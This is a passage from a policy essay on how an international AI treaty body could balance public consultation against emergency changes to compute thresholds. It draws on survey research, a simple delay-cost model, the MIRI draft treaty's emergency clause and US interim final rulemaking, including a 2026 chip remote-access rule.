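| | Extensive power over member states, against limited | −0.221 in the US, −0.182 in Germany |

In the first experiment, people valued a timely response about as much as public meetings. The results give a treaty body no clear reason to wait, because the delay might lose it as much confidence as it gained by being open. The researchers did not test the two together, so nobody knows whether people would forgive a delay if they knew it was meant for hearing their views.

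The second experiment is more favourable to participation. A treaty body that can stop training runs around the world has extensive power, which lowered confidence, but giving citizens a say raised it by more than twice that amount. Part of that gain may reflect dislike of the alternative, in which only powerful countries decide. The survey did not explain what "a say" involved, and many people would expect it to mean more than submitting a form online.

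The effects also depend on the subject. In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, public meetings raised confidence by 0.533 for the International Monetary Fund and 0.345 for the UN's work on military conflicts. The increase for the UN's work on climate change was 0.070, which could easily be due to chance. Dellmuth (2019) concluded in *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations* that trust in climate institutions follows people's political beliefs and not the institutions' qualities. An AI treaty would deal with security, where public meetings had some effect, but AI could become as politically divisive as climate change.

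There is also little sign that the public is already angry about being excluded. For *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, Ghassim surveyed around 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2018 and 2021 and found that most did not consider global governance highly undemocratic.

None of these experiments tested whether people would accept a limit that hurt them, or compared a decision made before public comment with one made after it. They also measured the confidence of ordinary people, but governments and AI companies are the ones that would have to comply with a computing limit. It is reasonable to expect consultation to increase acceptance somewhat, but the surveys don't show that the increase would be large enough to justify a dangerous delay.

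### An illustrative model of the delay

A simple model can combine these considerations. The numbers in it are invented and only illustrate the reasoning. Waiting T days for comments is worthwhile only if

qG + A > hT

Here q is the chance that comments improve the decision, G is the gain if they do, A is the value of greater acceptance, and h is the expected harm for each day the old rule stays in force. G, A and h must be in the same unit, such as lives or dollars.

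Let q = 0.1, G = 20,000 and A = 0. The comments are then worth 0.1 × 20,000 = 2,000. If h = 100, the break-even point is 20 days, so an eight-week comment period does more harm than good. If h = 10, the break-even point is 200 days, and the treaty body could hold a comment period and perhaps even an assembly. Acceptance can also change the answer. If A = 5,000, the break-even point at h = 100 rises from 20 days to 70, which is longer than the eight-week comment period.

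The decision therefore depends heavily on h, which nobody can measure directly. Suppose the old limit adds d to the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost L. Then

h = dL / 365

If L is 3.65 million, an added chance of 1% a year gives h = 100, and 0.1% gives h = 10. Experts on AI can easily disagree by a factor of ten. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that asked researchers at leading AI conferences how likely an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, would be if AI came to outperform people at every task. Thirty-eight percent of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. These estimates concern the whole future of AI, and turning them into the danger of eight more weeks under a particular limit takes further guesswork.

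This means that an expert body that both estimates h and decides whether a case is urgent can avoid criticism of its estimate by making the estimate high. This can happen even if its members are honest, because people who believe the danger is great will also believe there is no time to hear from critics.

G can also depend on h. Suppose comments might reveal a loophole that would undo half the protection of a limit meant to last a year. The loophole would cause a loss of 18,250 at h = 100 and 1,825 at h = 10. If comments have a one-in-ten chance of revealing it, the break-even wait is about 18 days in both cases, because greater danger increases the losses from the loophole and from delay in the same proportion. But the value of comments showing that the limit is unnecessary lies in the research and products they save. That value does not grow with the danger, so a high h is a reason not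 to wait for such comments.

The break-even point is the longest wait that avoids a net loss, but the best wait is usually much shorter. Suppose half of the value of comments arrives in the first ten days, half of the remainder in the next ten, and so on. The treaty body should stop waiting when another day of comments is worth less than the harm done by waiting for it. With the original numbers, that happens after about five days at h = 100 and 38 days at h = 10. Even when the danger is considerable, a few days of comment from people who know the subject might be better than none.

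### How a limit ages while people comment

Part of the daily harm comes from better algorithms. If the computation needed for a given capability falls steadily by a factor of a each year, then after T days a fixed limit permits as much capability as one that was looser by a factor of

a^(T/365)

when the wait began. The table shows the threefold rate from the 2024 estimate that Scher and colleagues cite and, since progress may be faster now, a sixfold rate.

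| Wait | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.09 | 1.16 |
| 56 days | 1.18 | 1.32 |
| 90 days | 1.31 | 1.56 |
| 180 days | 1.72 | 2.42 |
| 365 days | 3.00 | 6.00 |

After just over four years at the threefold rate, or just over two and a half at the sixfold rate, 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. A developer could then reach the capability that the treaty originally banned by training on 16 H100 chips for a week.

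Ageing also shortens the break-even wait in the model. If the daily harm starts at 10 and triples each year, in step with what the old limit permits, the break-even wait falls from 200 days to about 157. If the daily harm starts at 100, the wait falls by less than a day. Gradual ageing matters most for long consultations about moderate dangers.

The experts can offset steady progress by drafting a lower limit, but they may misjudge the rate. If they assumed threefold progress a year and the actual rate was sixfold, the limit would be about 19% too loose when it took effect after a 90-day wait. That error is fairly small compared with the uncertainty about where danger begins.

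Sudden advances like the transformer are harder to plan for. Scher and colleagues stress that one could come with little warning, whereas steady progress would give governments plenty of signs that the limit was failing. This is partly why they would restrict research into better algorithms as well as the size of training runs. If those restrictions worked, limits would stay effective for longer and the treaty body would have fewer urgent decisions to make.

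A compute limit becomes looser as algorithms improve, so leaving the number alone is also a decision. If a treaty body keeps a limit at 10²⁴ FLOP for a year while algorithms improve threefold, it allows much more capable models without consulting anyone. Lowering the limit in step with algorithms only keeps it as strict as before. The public could comment once on a formula for these cuts, including how the experts measure progress, and the experts could then apply it every few months without a new consultation. They would need to consult again only to change the formula or the level of risk behind it.

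### Why tightening can come first

The model so far treats every decision alike, but some mistakes are easier to undo than others. If the experts tighten a limit by mistake, they can usually reverse the change after reading the comments, and developers can start the training runs they postponed. But if the experts loosen a limit by mistake, someone may train a dangerous AI system before the comments arrive. Restoring the old limit won't remove that system, and its owner may already have copied it to other computers or published it.

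Let m be the chance that a proposed cut is a mistake, c the daily cost of a mistaken cut, and s the daily harm that a justified cut prevents. If the treaty body acts first and consults for T days, it expects to lose mcT. If it waits, it expects to lose (1 − m)sT. The length of the consultation cancels out, and acting first is better when

(1 − m)s > mc

If the cut is as likely to be right as wrong, the treaty body should act first whenever the harm the cut might prevent exceeds the daily cost to research and industry. If there is a 90% chance that the cut is a mistake, the harm must be more than nine times the cost. This comparison assumes that comments reveal the mistake and that the treaty body then corrects it. For simplicity, it leaves out acceptance and any improvements to a justified cut.

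Loosening a restriction requires a different calculation because the loss can be permanent. If there is a 1% chance that comments would prevent a loss of 1,000,000, and each day of waiting forgoes 100 in benefits, waiting is worthwhile for up to 100 days. If the possible loss is ten times as large, the limit is 1,000 days. Even a small chance of catching an irreversible mistake can justify a normal comment period.

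This suggests a rule for urgent decisions: a treaty body may tighten a limit before it hears comments, but must hear them before it loosens one. Officials can apply the rule without agreeing on h, because they only have to know whether a change tightens or loosens the limit, which is usually obvious for a computing limit. The rule also gives the experts less reason to exaggerate, because calling a situation urgent cannot help them approve something dangerous.

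### Problems with tightening first

The rule assumes that restrictions are reversible, which is only partly true. A large company can postpone a training run for two months, but a small one may run out of money, and a university team may break up when its grant ends. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that their agreement would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. They think the danger justifies these drawbacks, but someone who thinks the danger is much lower can agree about the drawbacks and reject the treaty.

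Lost benefits can be irreversible too. Chesterman and Hall expect that AI could transform health care, agriculture and scientific discovery. If a mistaken limit delays a medical treatment by a year, lifting the limit does not help patients who died in the meantime. The usual reply is that a catastrophe would kill far more people, and that a short delay to one kind of model seldom holds up a treatment for long. This reply is persuasive for a limit of a few months on the largest general models, but weaker for a broad limit that lasts for years or covers specialised medical systems. That is a good reason to keep urgent restrictions narrow. Scher and colleagues themselves want to exempt safe, specialised uses of AI.

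Sometimes restricting a technology is more dangerous than allowing it. During an outbreak of an engineered pathogen, an immediate ban on experiments with it could also stop work on a vaccine. A limit on training AI models might delay one that defenders need to fix software flaws. In such cases the treaty body has to decide whether a mistaken restriction or a mistaken permission would be easier to undo, and it may not be the restriction. The treaty could allow an urgent exemption for a named laboratory and purpose, since officials can supervise one laboratory far more closely than everyone a looser general rule would cover.

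The most serious problem is that temporary limits may become permanent. If a cut takes effect at once but a correction has to wait for comments, limits that are too strict will last longer than limits that are too lax. Suppose correcting a mistaken cut takes 109 days, as long as the British consultation and reply. With one such mistake a year, developers would spend about 30% of their time under a limit that should not exist. That may be tolerable, but the correction could also fail. Officials may hesitate to lift a limit because they risk blame for any later accident, while few people will blame them for a discovery that the limit prevented. Companies that already comply may also come to favor the limit because it keeps out new competitors.

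Scher and colleagues propose an agreement meant to last until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They suggest strict conditions for lifting its restrictions, such as a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). These conditions may be right for a treaty that governments have negotiated and ratified, but they would be much harder to defend for an emergency cut that a few experts had made in an afternoon.

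An expiry date would force the treaty body to justify keeping an emergency limit. But letting a limit expire loosens the restrictions, and the treaty body would break its own rule if it did that before hearing from the public. The comment period therefore has to start as soon as the emergency limit takes effect and end early enough for the experts to answer the comments before the limit expires.

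## Emergency decisions with consultation afterwards

A treaty body can act at once and still hear the public if its emergency decision is a provisional measure, which takes effect immediately but lapses unless it is later confirmed. The full procedure has five steps:

1. The treaty defines in advance which events allow officials to skip prior comment.
2. When such an event occurs, an official or small group changes the rule, which binds everyone from that moment.
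3. They publish what they changed, why it could not wait and what they have kept secret.
4. Anyone can comment while the measure is in force.
5. A higher organ considers the comments and then confirms the measure, changes it or lets it lapse.

If a new method made training 7.2 times as efficient, as the transformer did, the head of the agency could cut the limit from 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP the same day. Companies would have to comply while they disputed the change.

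### The emergency clause in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft on If Anyone Builds It lets the Director-General make "time-sensitive" changes at once if "inaction poses a security risk". These changes can apply to the training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. A change expires after thirty days unless the executive council approves it by its usual procedure, which is 24 hours of seeking consensus followed by a majority vote. The draft does not provide for published reasons or comments.

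This procedure is fast, and the thirty-day limit contains the harm from a mistake. But the trigger is very loose, because the draft does not define a security risk and almost any delay in tightening a limit on dangerous AI poses one. The Director-General does not have to show that the danger would arrive within thirty days, or that the council could not meet in time.

The clause also allows changes in either direction, so a Director-General could raise the limit on the grounds that defenders urgently need a larger model. In thirty days, a company with 10,000 H100 chips could complete about 25 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the models would still exist after the old limit returned. The treaty should allow emergency changes only to lower the limit, because a mistaken cut is usually easier to reverse than a mistaken increase.

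Even tightening the rules can have drastic effects. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the full text on the same website, requires governments to prevent banned research and penalise people who do it, and forbids governments to assist it by funding, teaching or publishing it. An emergency change to the research boundary could therefore make a university course illegal overnight. It could also silence useful critics, since an engineer who thought the Director-General had overestimated a new method might have to describe the method to explain why. The agency would need a confidential channel for such comments.

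Thirty days may also be too short for an emergency change to the size threshold for monitored clusters. When the treaty starts, governments get 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s and move it to a declared facility. If the Director-General lowered the threshold to eight chips, the change could lapse while governments were still looking for the smaller clusters. A more sensible emergency measure could require owners to register these clusters and leave the chips where they are.

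The draft requires a government that takes "protective actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities, to publish a statement at the start, or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the action's purpose, identify its targets and say when it will end. The council then reviews the action and reports to the conference of the parties. The emergency clause does not require a public statement, but the drafters could easily extend the requirement to emergency thresholds. As the text stands, the Director-General may share detailed information with the public if the Director-General decides that this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

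### Ways around the thirty-day limit

The draft does not prohibit the Director-General from reissuing the same change on day 31, and twelve in a row would last 360 days. The council could recall the Director-General, but only by a two-thirds majority. With all 15 members voting, six supporters could block the recall, so the Director-General could keep renewing a limit that nine members opposed.

Pause orders are another way around the limit. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, the agency can halt a training run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe to continue. The draft sets no end date for such an order. Officials could pause every run above 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP and get most of the effect of a new threshold without asking the council. A pause of one run has to be quick and may have to stay confidential, but an order covering a class of runs is a general rule and should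 expire on the same terms as other general rules.

Opponents of an emergency limit also have a shortcut, which is to boycott the vote. The council needs ten of its 15 members for a quorum, so if six stay away, it cannot vote and the limit lapses. If everyone attends and votes, defeating the limit takes eight votes. The treaty could remove this advantage by extending the limit for one week if the council lacks a quorum and letting whoever attends the next meeting decide.

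### The version with two vetoes

Scher and colleagues keep the thirty days and the same loose trigger, but the United States and China, the two initial council members, must both agree to continue a change. Their proposal has no 24-hour period, no majority vote, and no conference of the parties to which anyone could appeal.

It is unclear whether either country could stop an emergency change within the first thirty days. The veto in the emergency clause covers only changes that continue past thirty days, but another paragraph gives each council member a veto over any decision of the technical body. Scher and colleagues write that rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". If this broader veto applies from the first day, one government could cancel an urgent limit within hours to help its own companies.

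The vetoes would make endless renewal less likely, and a lapse would be less dangerous than under the other version. Every training run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, so either government could still block individual runs if an emergency limit lapsed. But this protects people elsewhere only if Washington or Beijing shares their concern. A country using its veto should at least have to publish its reasons, so that others could answer them.

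### Room for comments in thirty days

Under the version on If Anyone Builds It, the council needs little more than a day to decide. That leaves about four weeks in which the public could comment without delaying the new limit at all. The drafters could use the time as follows:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The new limit takes effect. The Director-General publishes the old and new figures, the reasons for urgency and a note on what is secret. |
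| 1–14 | Anyone may comment. Developers can send sensitive material confidentially. |
| 15–24 | The secretariat answers the main objections and recommends confirming, changing or withdrawing the limit. |
| 25–28 | Council members study the comments and the answers. |
| 29–30 | The council seeks consensus for 24 hours and then votes. |

At present the council could vote knowing only what the Director-General and its member governments had told it. Public comments would also let it hear from engineers who had found a loophole and hospitals that could not comply. A Director-General who expected public criticism within two weeks would have reason to check the evidence more carefully before acting.

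Two weeks is too short for most people, though, and favours companies with full-time staff. The first round should therefore cover only whether the emergency is real, whether the rule has gaps and whom it harms unexpectedly. The council's first approval should last another 120 days at most. That would leave time for a normal comment period of 60 days, a written reply and a final vote. The British government's consultation on smoking and vaping took 109 days from opening to reply, so 120 days is tight but realistic.

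### Good cause and interim final rules

Since 1946, the United States has let agencies issue rules before consulting the public. An agency may skip the draft stage if it finds "good cause" to believe that prior comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must include this finding in the rule and briefly explain its reasons.

The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024) explains the three grounds for skipping public comment. Comment is impracticable if the delay would keep an agency from doing its job on time. It is unnecessary if the rule is routine and trivial, or if the agency has no choice about the content. It is contrary to the public interest in the rare case where the normal procedure would itself do harm.

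Agencies can use a direct final rule for a trivial change, which takes effect only if nobody submits a significant objection, and an interim final rule for an urgent one, which generally takes effect at once and is open to comment afterwards. The conference recommends a comment period of at least 30 days for interim final rules, and in most cases at least 60, especially for rules with large economic effects. Agencies should then answer all significant comments in a new final rule that reaffirms, modifies or withdraws the first.

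The conference also wants agencies to invite comments on the claim of urgency itself. A treaty body should do the same, because a company might accept the new threshold but have evidence that the experts had known about the problem for months.

American courts can review these claims. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, judges most often accept a threat to public health or welfare as a reason to skip comment, but only if the agency has documented the threat. They sometimes reject the agency's reasons and may strike down the rule. They are less likely to do so if the agency takes comments afterwards and issues a replacement, since the complaint about the original rule may then be moot. This encourages agencies to consult late rather than not at all, but it also means that an agency that invented an emergency may avoid a ruling against it.

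The main weakness of interim final rules is that they need not expire. A US agency's interim rule generally stays in force if the agency does nothing, whereas an emergency change under the MIRI draft ends unless the council acts.

### How often agencies act first and never reply

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) found that from 2003 to 2010, agencies published about 35% of major rules and about 44% of other rules without first publishing a draft. Major rules are those with large economic effects, such as $100 million or more a year. An earlier GAO review found that agencies skipped the draft for 11 of 61 major rules (18%) from 1997.

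The US Government Accountability Office examined 123 major rules that agencies had issued without first seeking public comment. Agencies asked for comments on 77 of these after publication. For 26 of the 77, they had neither responded to the comments nor issued a follow-up rule by the middle of 2012. One of those 26, which defined a "pre-existing condition" for President Obama's health care reform, had drawn 4,627 comments.

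Consultation after a rule is issued can still be useful, because when agencies responded to comments, they often improved the rule. But US law does not require agencies to answer comments on a rule they issued without a draft. GAO recommended that the White House budget office encourage them to reply. The budget office disagreed that guidance would help much, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

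GAO did not assess whether the agencies' reasons were sound, so these figures do not show how many emergencies were false. For 84 of the 123 rules, agencies cited a law that allowed or required them to skip the draft, dictated the content or set a deadline they thought too short for comments. Many of the rules were not responses to danger. A treaty body that began its yearly review late would also be tempted to use its deadline as a reason to skip consultation, but a deadline it has known about for a year should never count as an emergency.

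In a new review covering January 2013 to January 2025, GAO found that agencies cited good cause for about 71% of major interim final rules. According to Legis1, a political news and data service that summarised the review, there were 116 of these rules, and agencies requested comments on 99% of them. In the earlier sample, agencies requested comments on 63% of the rules. Part of the rise is due to a difference in what GAO counted, since interim final rules normally include a request for comments, whereas the earlier sample included every kind of major rule issued without a draft.

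Legis1 concluded that the exception had become a standard tool and that late comments had little practical influence. The first claim has some support, since agencies used expedited procedures every year, but outside the pandemic they issued only two to ten major rules a year this way. The 99% figure does not measure influence, and GAO's earlier finding on improved rules suggests that late comments had more influence than Legis1 concluded.

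In 2020 and 2021, agencies issued 55 expedited major rules in response to COVID-19, which were less likely than other major rules to include information on economic effects. An expert body would probably also have little time to estimate costs on the day it cut a threshold. It should therefore have to publish a cost estimate before the council votes on whether to keep the cut.

### The US rule on remote access to AI chips

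In November 2026, the United States used an interim final rule to set a threshold for computing power. Export controls already required licences to ship advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

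"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how fast chips can calculate. An H100 chip has 15,824 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. That many chips would take about 15 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at the speeds Scher and colleagues assume.

The bureau released the text on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later. Comments close on 19 January 2027, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Data centres that already served the affected companies have 90 days, until 17 February, to obtain a licence. That leaves the bureau about four weeks after comments close to correct mistakes before the licence deadline. Morrison Foerster suggested that companies comment on the threshold and on how the rule adds up the chips in linked data centres. Comments are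 most likely to help on technical points like these.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, calls the rule "long-awaited" and traces the gap in the export controls to an official opinion from 2009, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014. Even after so many years, another 60 days could have done harm, because a published draft would have told Chinese companies how long they had left to rent chips and train models. That is a good argument for acting before consulting, but not for leaving the rule in place indefinitely. The bureau's notice gives an effective date and a deadline for comments, but no expiry date.

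The AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier interim final rule on chip exports, shows what can happen without a deadline for confirmation. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as both the last day for comments and the day companies generally had to comply, so the bureau could not have answered the last comments before then. That month, a new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the bureau formally rescinded it only in November 2026, 22 months after issuing it. Morrison Foerster reports that it was unclear in the meantime which parts were still valid. If the rule had needed confirmation within six months, companies would have known by the summer of 2025 whether it still applied.

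Another interim final rule, which extended controls to affiliates of companies on US restriction lists, lasted about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it. Governments can evidently withdraw a provisional rule quickly when they want to, so an expiry date is more useful for rules that nobody has a strong reason to defend or remove.

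| Procedure | Trigger | Duration | Consultation afterwards | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US interim final rule under good cause | Prior comment is impracticable or against the public interest | Until the agency replaces or withdraws it, unless it sets an expiry date | Recommended: at least 30 days, usually 60; no legal duty to reply | Courts, if someone sues |
| US direct final rule | Prior comment is unnecessary | Permanent, but takes effect only without significant objections | Recommended: at least 30 days, before it takes effect | Recommended: the agency withdraws it after a significant objection |
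| US chip rule, November 2026 | Use of overseas data centres in ways that threaten US security | No expiry date given with the effective date | 60 days | No date given for a reply |
| MIRI, version on If Anyone Builds It | Inaction poses a security risk | 30 days | None | Majority of the council members present and voting |
| MIRI, version by Scher and colleagues | Inaction poses a security risk | 30 days | None | The United States and China, each with a veto |

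The MIRI drafts are stricter about expiry, and the American procedures are better at hearing objections. A treaty could combine the two.

### Preventing false emergencies and endless renewals

An expiry date works only if officials cannot reset it. The Director-General should be able to issue an emergency measure once, and only the council should be able to extend it. A fixed maximum, such as the 150 days in the timetable above, would force a permanent decision. The ban on reissuing a measure should also cover measures that are substantially the same. Otherwise the Director-General could replace a limit of 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP with one of 1.39 × 10²³ and restart the time limit. New evidence could justify a new measure, but the Director-General should have to publish it or show it to independent reviewers.

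Outside reviewers would be the best protection against invented urgency. American judges ask whether an agency documented the threat, and a treaty body without a court could give this task to three outside specialists with security clearance. The Director-General would have to close and date its file on the threat on the day of the decision. Within a week, the reviewers would say whether the file justified acting before public comment. They would leave the limit in force, since suspending it could be dangerous, but would publish their opinion before the council voted.

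Reviewers should judge the decision by what the Director-General knew at the time. If a justified emergency limit would prevent far more harm than a mistaken one would cause, it can be reasonable to impose the limit even when it is probably a mistake. A careful Director-General might therefore impose many limits that later lapse. A better sign of abuse than lapsed limits would be a series of decisions based on thin evidence, or on evidence that had been available for months. If reviewers found this twice in a year, the treaty could require the council chair to co-sign further emergency measures.

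Deadlines for officials need consequences as well. US law generally makes major rules wait 60 days before they take effect, though agencies can claim good cause here too. GAO (2026) found that 119 of the 462 major rules issued between January 2021 and January 2025 had dates inconsistent with that period. Under a treaty, a measure should end early if the Director-General has not published reasons within, say, three days. Losing the measure over a late document would be serious if the danger were real, so the council should be able to keep it in force by taking it over and publishing reasons itself.

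### Consulting before the emergency

If the treaty body writes an emergency plan in advance, the public has time to consider it. Miotti's draft treaty would require governments to develop such plans and test them regularly. Governments would have to show that they could stop a training run before or immediately after it crossed the limit, or cut off access to a dangerous model. The draft does not provide for public comment on the plans, but a treaty body could easily add it because most of a plan is not secret.

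People could comment on what counts as an emergency, what officials may change and who gets an exemption. A hospital might point out that a general halt would interrupt a system it uses for patients. The plan could then exempt such systems in advance. Companies could explain how long they need to shut down a run safely. A citizens' assembly could advise on harder questions, such as how strong the evidence must be before officials stop research that might save lives.

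The trigger could be numerical. The Director-General might act, for example, if two independent teams found that the computation needed for a given capability had fallen by at least half within 90 days. A sudden 7.2-fold gain would meet this condition, but steady progress would not, since even a sixfold yearly improvement falls short of a halving in 90 days. The plan could also set the response in advance by letting the Director-General cut the limit by the same factor as the measured gain. The emergency limit would then be about as strict as the one the public had already discussed.

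A developer might evade a published trigger by keeping a new method secret, or by releasing it in stages small enough to stay below the threshold. Some dangers will also fit no definition written beforehand. The treaty should therefore keep a general emergency power as a fallback, but measures taken under it should expire sooner. A measure that followed the published plan could last thirty days, and any other measure ten. Officials would then have a reason to keep the plan up to date, and the council would look soonest at the decisions the public had never had a chance to discuss.

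Operational details, such as how inspectors find hidden chips, should stay out of the published plan. Independent observers could still attend the exercises and report whether governments stopped a test run in time. The exercises should include the consultation, so that if the secretariat can't translate, sort and answer a thousand practice comments in ten days, it learns this before a real emergency and can hire more staff or ask for a longer timetable.
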